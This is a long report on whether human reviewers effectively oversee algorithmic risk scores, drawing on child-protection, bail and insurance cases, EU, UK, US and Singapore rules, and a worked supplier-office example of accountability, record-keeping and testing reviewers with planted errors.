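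For a time the software read some of its inputs as zero and displayed wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations seemed to support these decisions, since social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

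Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the "mandatory" label, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled reports may have deserved a visit anyway, but the two rates would probably have differed more if staff had recognised most of the mistakes.

This evidence from a live system is encouraging, but it has a few weaknesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged whether a decision was correct by the recalculated score, not by what happened to the child. Some scores also changed because the records did, for example when a different adult turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. An investigation can uncover such facts, which would raise the recalculated scores of the reports that staff had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros, but their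 comparison includes both.

The staff also had two advantages that other offices may lack. They could look up the original records, which were right even when the score was wrong, and they had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills tested something close to free override in a randomised trial. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software showed them a score for randomly chosen households and hid it for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

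The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. When teams had the score, an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Admissions with injuries were 21% lower, though that difference is less certain (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not change, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores.

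The score summarised the family's history but did not cover the new allegation. When teams had the score, they talked more about who had custody and what had changed. They also had good reasons not to visit some high-scoring families. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Similarly, a review by the office may not reduce the high risk of a supplier at 30% if the supplier's bank already has an accountant on site.

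Forcing the county's teams to investigate the highest scores would have caught little that they missed once they had the score. Among children with a score of 20 who were not investigated, later harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average if the team had seen the score, compared with almost 0.6 if it had not. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had picked the 30% of children to investigate. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, the teams that had it did about as well or slightly better, with any difference within the margin of error. But both comparisons are calculations. The trial tested whether to show teams the score, not whether to let them override it, and its main result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance.

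### Courts

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signature or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, based mainly on age and criminal history. In 1,891 cases, the trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

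By the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 76% when the judge could. The judge overrode 232 of the 948 visible recommendations and was more lenient than the tool in 162 of those cases. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following it would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail would have had to pay it.

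The judge's overrides seem to have helped in this court, assuming that needless bail and a missed crime are equally bad. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. The data are still interim, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluates only one judge.

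The most discouraging result, also about bail, comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges did about as well as if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events. The version for the *Review of Economic Studies* also gives the 90% figure. The study used data from a single US city from October 2016 onwards, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

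In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that gave job applicants a test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation had workers who left sooner.

Allowing only the people who are good at overriding to do it requires enough decisions per person to tell skill from luck. A court system with thousands of decisions per judge may have enough, but an office where five analysts make a total of 40 overrides a year, or about eight each, has far too few.

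In Virginia, judges receive a risk assessment when they sentence some offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The assessment did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. The clearest pattern in their 2019 working paper was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, who have a high risk of reoffending but whom courts have long considered less to blame.

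### Why the results differ

Private information explains part of the difference. The Colorado score did not include the allegation that the team was discussing, and the Wisconsin tool used only a few facts. Overrides have a good chance of helping when people know something important and know that the score leaves it out. Grimon and Mills even suggest that giving an algorithm less data may help, because people are then clear about what they have to add. Removing data seems a big loss for an office that clears 600 suppliers without any review, but the office could at least give its analysts a list of what the model uses.

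People may also override a score because they have a different goal. The Virginia judges may have predicted reoffending well and still thought a long sentence wrong for a 19-year-old. A study that counts only new crimes will record this as a mistake. Likewise, an analyst might accept a supplier scored at 20% because nobody else makes the part. That can be a sound decision whether or not the score is right, and the head of purchasing may prefer to make it a rule. The form for recording reasons should therefore separate "the data are wrong", "I know a fact the model lacks", "we have another goal" and "general impression". The office can then check whether each kind of override works, and may find that it can stop accepting "general impression" as a reason.

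Incentives can change how often people override a score without making them better at deciding when to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual rate, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made the judges more cautious without improving their accuracy.

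*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a better result, from a randomised trial with credit committees at a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. Credit scores made the committees more productive and the lending more profitable. Committee members also put in more effort when they knew a score was coming but had not yet seen it. The trial did not test overrides directly, but it gives another reason to have analysts record their own estimate before they see the score.

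Finally, people need to find out how their decisions turned out. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), learning the correct answer after each case helps people assess their own accuracy and the AI's. But a judge who demands bail never learns what the defendant would have done without it, and an analyst who refuses a supplier rarely learns whether it would have delivered. Researchers who want to test overrides have the same problem.

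### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If an analyst accepts a supplier that the model would refuse, the office will see whether the supplier fails, but it won't if she refuses one that the model would accept. The office could therefore have evidence of every override that let in a bad supplier and of none that turned away a good one.

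One way to deal with this is to work out the best and worst cases. Say the analysts refuse 10 suppliers that the model would have accepted. If all 10 would have failed, the refusals saved €440,000 (10 × €50,000 in avoided losses, minus 10 × €6,000 in forgone savings). If none would have failed, the refusals cost €60,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive similar limits for comparing people with an algorithm acting alone, and the limits are tighter when the people and the algorithm mostly agree.

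Comparing analysts can help the office estimate how some of the suppliers it refused would have performed. If the office assigns files at random, a lenient analyst will accept some suppliers of a kind that a strict one refuses, and their results suggest how the suppliers the strict analyst refused would have done. Several studies of bail use differences between judges in this way. The office can also check whether the suppliers it refused went bankrupt, though late deliveries and unsafe parts are harder to trace.

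### Testing the overrides

Suppose the model recommends refusing 120 suppliers and the analysts accept 40 of them, with an average score of 15%. Six should fail if the scores are right. Eight do, or 20%. With $\hat p = 0.2$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true failure rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 10\%\text{ to }35\%$$

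The interval contains 15%, so these results don't show that the analysts chose worse than the scores implied. If each of the 40 suppliers had a 15% chance of failing, 8 or more would fail about one year in four. The interval also contains 12%, the rate at which accepting a supplier breaks even, so the data don't show whether the overrides helped or lost money. The failure of a fifth of these suppliers is therefore very weak evidence for banning overrides.

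More data would help, but collecting enough would take years. If the observed failure rate stayed at 20%, the office would need about 200 overrides, or five years' worth, before the interval excluded 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%, it would need about 430, or nearly 11 years' worth. Counting late deliveries as well would give an earlier indication.

The comparison assumes that the 15% is accurate, and more overrides would not test that assumption. If suppliers with such scores really fail 25% of the time, the analysts picked well, and 20% is an improvement. The office has no results for the other suppliers with similar scores because it refused them. It could place small trial orders with a few of those, chosen at random, and see whether they fail more often than the ones the analysts vouched for. It should exclude makers of brake parts from the trial.

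Random assignment can also test the rule as a whole. The office could split the 400 files at random, allow overrides in one half and follow the model in the other. Suppose these are the results:

| | Accepted | Survived | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides allowed (200 files) | 160 | 148 | 12 |
| Model followed (200 files) | 140 | 132 | 8 |

Nobody can know how many of the refused suppliers were sound, but because the suppliers were split at random, both halves should contain about the same number of sound ones. If the first half accepted 16 more sound suppliers, it must have wrongly refused about 16 fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare the judge's errors with and without the recommendation. Here the 20 extra acceptances saved €120,000 and the 4 extra failures cost €200,000, so overrides lost €80,000. With so few failures, this loss could easily be due to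 chance, so the office would need to continue the trial for several years or share it with other firms to get a more reliable result.

The company needs a rule to use until it can run the tests. For most files, the best rule is probably to let analysts override a score if they record the fact that justifies the override and its source, since that takes a few minutes and makes the later tests possible. If a supplier makes brake parts and its risk score is above the cutoff, a second analyst should read the file before anyone accepts the supplier. An analyst who wants to stop an order because a furnace has burned down should be able to do so at once and explain afterwards.

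## Deciding who answers for the decision and what is recorded

Suppose the invented office buys its scoring model from a software company, and the model gives a maker of brake parts a 3% chance of serious failure. An analyst reads the file and accepts the score, and the head of purchasing signs a list of forty approvals that includes this one. Months later the parts fail and drivers are hurt. The software company points to its contract, which describes the score as "decision support". The analyst says the score was low, and the head of purchasing says an analyst had checked the file. Although all three are telling the truth, none of them answers for the decision.

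### How responsibility is lost

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find one whose contribution justifies holding them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make the problem worse because people blame the machine, treat bugs as inevitable, and let companies own software without being liable for what it does.

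Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also looks at how automation had left them with little practice at taking over in such a situation.

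A later case fits her description well. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was distracted by her phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did neglect her job, so a person who serves as a crumple zone can still be partly at fault. But Uber had assigned her alone to watch a machine that rarely needed her to intervene, a task people do badly.

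Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. In the invented office, the analyst is the obvious candidate for blame because her name is on the file, even though she can't inspect the model and didn't set the threshold.

Ben Green made the broadest case against relying on such reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and helps both agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review.

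Green's second point seems stronger than his first. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania and Colorado used their discretion well, so people can sometimes do the job. But hardly any organisation that relies on a reviewer has tested whether she can do it, and Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation.

Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that keeps people responsible for what a system does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands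 both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

The brake-parts decision may fail both conditions. If the office cares about injuries but the model treats a late bankruptcy and a faulty brake as the same "serious failure", the system doesn't track the office's reasons. If the vendor's engineers don't know that the office buys brakes, and the analyst doesn't know what data the score uses, it is hard to trace the outcome to anyone with the right understanding. This account has the advantage that the responsible person need not be the last one to handle the file. Its weakness is that an office can easily claim to meet the second condition by sending a junior analyst on a half-day course.

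Some arguments for a human decision-maker have little to do with catching errors. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that those who judge others should be people who could one day be judged in the same way, even if a machine would judge more accurately. Their argument is about criminal justice, and it has less force when a manufacturer chooses where to buy office supplies. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several purposes a human can serve, including correcting errors, explaining a decision, treating the person affected with respect, slowing the process down, and being somebody to hold liable.

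This is a good but incomplete reply to Green. A supplier that believes the office has mixed up its accounts needs a person to complain to, even if that person would not have found the mistake alone. But Crootof and her colleagues also want organisations to decide which purpose the person serves and equip them for it. An analyst whose job is to hear complaints shouldn't appear in the office's risk register as the safeguard against the model's errors.

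### The nH Predict case

A lawsuit in Minnesota depends on who decided to stop paying for patients' care. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run, government-funded insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued in November 2023. According to their complaint, Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and the family then spent about $150,000 on his care before he died.

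The patients allege that the program, in effect, made the decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that this matters legally because the plan's own documents stated that clinicians would decide. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, saying that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

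In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT drew on internal documents and former employees to report that managers at the company told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

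Suppose a case manager has 100 patients with estimated stays of 20 days each, or 2,000 days in all. If the 1% target applies to her total, she can add 20 days. Two patients who each need ten more days would use them up, and after that she could extend one stay only by shortening another. She could still override the estimate for any single patient, but rarely for all the patients who needed it.

The best-known number in the case, a 90% error rate for the program, is much weaker evidence. The complaint bases it on appeals, which patients won about nine times out of ten. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

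*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's investigations subcommittee, reports that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating more of its process during this period, but the figures can't show which refusals were wrong or how much nH Predict contributed to the increase.

The court has not ruled on any of this. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. He later clarified that these cover only breaches of the plan's own terms, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over internal records, including, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The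 et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, records on whether the company designed the program to override doctors' judgement. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* calls the order broad, although the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) says the court granted the patients' request only in part.

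The latest dispute is over the insurer's request to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set with a regulator. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September the magistrate judge let the insurer add the defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the entry in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The ruling doesn't mean that the defence is right.

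A company that promises that people make the decisions may now have to prove it with its records. In February 2024, the US Medicare agency told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's care.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

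A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be left with a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

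The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". If the invented office's model recommended refusing 120 suppliers and the analysts accepted 40 of them anyway, it would be hard to argue that the score decides. It would be much easier if they accepted only one. The GDPR protects people and not companies, so the question of whether the score decides would arise under it only for sole traders, but it is worth asking about every supplier.

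In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which have applied since February 2026. For most kinds of data, a firm can now make significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions, if it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, but under this test they must consider much the same question.

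Neither text explains what makes involvement meaningful. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A head of purchasing who signs forty approvals at once has the authority but has considered no data, so her signature adds nothing to the analyst's review.

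### What firms have to arrange

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

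Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to start. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers deployers as well as providers.

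Organisations that use AI of any kind must already take measures to develop their staff's understanding of it. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent. The list of high-risk systems covers the credit scoring of people but not of companies, so the invented office's model is probably outside it.

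US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, recommends that banks name the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, keep an inventory of models and validate the ones they buy. It also keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the faults fixed. An office would most easily forget the need for standing. For example, a junior analyst may see that the model misjudges start-ups but find nobody who will act on it.

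The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software, so it covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a panel of simulated experts or a rule that automatically approves everyone below 1%.

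On 7 October 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published guidelines that cover all forms of AI and all financial institutions. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, firms must meet the governance requirements by October 2027 and the rest, including testing and human oversight, a year later. Boards and senior managers must make clear who is accountable for what. The inventory of AI systems must identify the people accountable for each one, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Firms also remain accountable for AI that others build or run for them, and should consider limiting or replacing a vendor's system if they can't reduce its risks to an acceptable level.

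Under the European SCHUFA judgment, a company that calculates a decisive score has duties of its own, while under the Singapore guidelines the firm that uses the score can't pass its duties on to the vendor. These rules are compatible, and an office could reasonably want both a vendor that has to explain its scores and a manager who answers for having bought them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

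Someone can have the authority to intervene and still be unable to. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed this problem in September 2025 in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, which adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system when that is right, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is actually trying to reduce the risk.

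Between 2014 and 2019, a program in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The program's output also made it hard to judge whether a category was right, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

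Australia's Robodebt scheme did not meet the fourth condition. From 2016 to 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could have stopped wrong notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they processed. If STAT's reporting is accurate, naviHealth's target had a similar effect. Such targets can deter staff from overriding the system even when they are allowed to, because each override counts against the person who makes it.

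Oversight by well-meaning analysts can also fail when the employer's goal is the problem. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow the recommendations of an AI designed to be fair than those of one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests first. An office therefore can't rely on its analysts to correct their employer's policy, and someone outside the purchasing department has to review it.

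The EDPS also recommends that organisations investigate the whole system after a failure rather than scapegoat the operator. If an analyst missed a warning, the office should check how many other warnings she received that day. The paper doesn't interpret the law, and its evidence is mostly examples of failure, so it can't show how often the four conditions are enough. They are still a quick test to apply to any job before assigning it to someone.

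### An allocation for the supplier office

A decision owner is the named person who has authority over a risk decision and answers for it. The office needs several, because the brake-parts case involved several decisions:

| What | Decision owner | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Head of risk data | Choosing the vendor, testing each version, comparing scores with actual failures |
| The thresholds | Head of purchasing | How many failures the office accepts, and how many files each analyst gets |
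| The expert panel | Facilitator | Clear questions, a suitable mix of experts and an honest summary |
| Use of the panel's estimate | Head of logistics | Buying or not buying extra stock |
| A single supplier | The analyst who signs | Reading the file, using the facts in it and giving a true reason |
| A brake-parts maker above 12% | Head of purchasing, after a second analyst has read the file | Accepting a dangerous risk |
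| Stopping automatic approval | Any analyst | Saying at once what looks wrong |
| Restarting it | Heads of risk data and purchasing, together | Showing that someone has fixed the fault |

The vendor doesn't work for the office, so it isn't on the list. The contract can still impose duties on it, such as announcing every version change and supplying test results. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may keep their code, data or methods secret. If a vendor won't disclose even a version number, the head of risk data should answer for buying the model anyway.

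With this allocation, the office can ask what kind of failure it has had. When the head of purchasing set the threshold, she accepted that about 3 of the 600 cleared suppliers would fail each year. If 9 fail in a year, the head of risk data has to explain the scores. If a supplier fails after an analyst ignored a safety recall in its file, the analyst answers for it. The person who assigned the analyst's files also answers for it if the analyst had 60 to read that week.

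The maker of brake parts got a single review because its score of 3% was below 12%. The head of purchasing therefore answers for a rule that gave brakes and paper clips the same review below that score. The analyst answers only for what she could have found in the file, and the head of risk data answers for whether brake makers with a score of 3% fail about 3% of the time. Each person can be fully responsible for their own part, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100.

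Stopping the system should be easy because a needless stop costs little. The software clears about 12 suppliers a week. If it stops for a week and the analysts review those suppliers at €200 each, that costs about €2,300. Even if the scores are right, the reviews recover half of that in averted losses, so each false alarm costs about €1,150 and the office can afford a few. Two owners have to agree to restart the system because the people who want it back may be the ones with the backlog.

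The office also has to decide how to judge its analysts. An analyst who correctly accepts ten suppliers, each with a 10% risk of failing, has a 65% chance of seeing at least one fail ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). If failures alone count against her, she will refuse good suppliers or stay close to the score because it gives her an excuse. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research on this problem, found that having to justify a judgement made people think more carefully only if they knew about it before forming an opinion and expected an informed audience that cared how they reached the judgement and whose own view they didn't know. When people knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to say it. The head of purchasing should therefore keep her opinion of a supplier to herself until the analyst has written hers.

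### What a record must hold

A record is good enough if someone who wasn't there can work out what the office knew, which rules applied and why the person decided as she did. For one supplier, it has to hold:

1. The decision, the date and time, the name of the decision owner and her authority at that moment.
2. What the contract was for and what a failure could lead to.
3. A copy of the data that the model received, with sources and dates. A link isn't enough, because the accounts behind it will change.
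4. The version of the model, the score, and any warning that the software displayed.
5. The thresholds in force, who approved them and the estimates behind them.
6. The analyst's own estimate, and whether she entered it before or after seeing the score.
7. Facts from outside the model's data, such as a phone call with a driver, with their source.
8. The reason for the decision, whether or not it followed the score.
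9. Any second reader's opinion, including disagreement, and whether that reader knew the first analyst's view.
10. What happened later, as a dated addition that leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

Items 3 and 4 are enough to reproduce a fixed formula's score but may not be enough to reproduce a language model's. For a language model, the office also has to keep the full prompt, the settings and every answer, including those from runs it didn't use.

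Items 3 to 5 matter most when the software goes wrong. The Allegheny County study of faulty scores depended on a record of the scores hotline staff had seen. If the county had kept only the corrected scores, staff who followed a faulty score would have appeared to be ignoring good advice.

Software can fill in most of the record, so the analyst only has to enter an estimate, a few facts and a reason. A reason such as "score acceptable" is no use because a colleague can't check it. It takes half a minute longer to write one that a colleague can check, such as "Score of 9%, but the supplier showed me a signed two-year contract on 3 May".

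The AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months, which would be too short here. The model predicts failure within a year, so the office would delete the evidence before half of the outcomes were known. It should keep records at least until the contract has ended and any claim over it has expired. It should remove personal details, such as those of sole traders, when it no longer needs them.

Detailed records can also hurt the office, as UnitedHealth may find when the patients' lawyers read its files, and some managers will conclude that it is safer to write less. Keeping fewer records protects the company only if its decisions were bad. An analyst who had a sound reason for accepting a supplier that later failed can't prove it without a note written at the time, and people who already know that the supplier failed are poor judges of what she should have foreseen.

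### Anonymous experts in an accountable study

A Delphi study can still record who gave which estimate, because the experts need to be anonymous only to one another. The facilitator and an auditor can know who gave each estimate. This addresses the critic Harold Sackman, who objected that nobody on an anonymous panel is accountable for what they say, and some later writers, who worried that this encourages hasty answers.

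For the port study, the facilitator could give each of the seven experts a code and keep the list of names apart from the answers. The office's internal auditor would hold a second copy of the list and could read the original answers to check whether the facilitator had left out an inconvenient argument. The final report would name all seven experts and their interests without linking anyone to an estimate. Readers could then see that one expert had negotiated for the dockers' union, which might gain if the office feared a strike.

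Replacing names with codes gives little anonymity in a panel of seven. An expert who writes that the union has been saving since the spring has probably revealed who he is. The facilitator can reword such comments before circulating them, as long as the originals stay in the file. Before the first round, the experts should also be told who can see their names and what would justify linking a name to an answer. Suspected fraud, an undeclared interest or a court order would be good reasons. A director's annoyance at a high estimate is not a good reason, and experts who think it could be used as one will write what the director wants.

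The experts answer for declaring their interests, estimating honestly and giving their real reasons, but not for whether the port closes. A closure wouldn't prove that an expert who said 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The office can compare the estimates under each code with outcomes over twenty or thirty questions and invite the better forecasters back.

The head of logistics answers for the stock, and she can't defend her decision just by citing the panel's median. She should record that she saw the whole spread, including the two estimates above 12%, and explain why she used the median. If the panel consisted of simulated experts, the codes wouldn't stand for real people, so the facilitator who chose the language model and worded the question would also have to answer for the estimates.

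## Testing whether the oversight catches errors

A low rate of reported errors can mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are inattentive, and so can a low override rate. Suppose the invented office's analysts read 400 files in a year and correctly report 8 wrong scores, a rate of 2%. They caught every error if those 8 were the only ones, but missed four out of five if there were 40.

The office can't use the analysts' activity or confidence to judge whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that did programming work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. Similarly, an analyst could open every document in a file without noticing that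 the accounts belong to another company.

### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to plant errors that the office already knows about and count how many the analysts catch. The office could run it like this:

1. Choose errors that someone can verify. A supplier's failure doesn't prove that its score of 3% was wrong, but a score calculated from another company's accounts is plainly wrong. Missing court filings and debts entered in the wrong currency would also work.
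2. Spread 50 faulty copies of live files over the year. The analysts know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are involved.
3. Keep the copies away from real decisions. The software blocks any order or letter that a copy would trigger. Once the analyst has decided, it reveals the test and gives her the correct file to decide afresh. It also keeps the copies out of the model's training data.
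4. Count false alarms as well. A clerk verifies the scores of 350 other live files against the original documents, and the office counts how many of those the analysts flag. Otherwise an analyst who flagged everything would get a perfect result.

Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a test with planted errors measures detection only for the kinds of error planted. Detection also depends on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. An office that plants only very large errors will therefore overestimate how often its analysts catch smaller ones.

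The test should also measure what the analysts notice, not only what they do. The *EduPanel* experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings almost as rarely after an error (21% of the time) as after a correct rating (17%). Counting only the revisions would therefore have revealed little about what they had noticed.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

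Many airports already test their screeners this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, a message immediately shows that it was fake, and the screener examines the image again with the item removed.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. The software inserted a fake item into 2.9% of images. To find out whether the results reflected real skill, the researchers compared them with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose hit rate on fake items was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding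 a real one, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85% of them.

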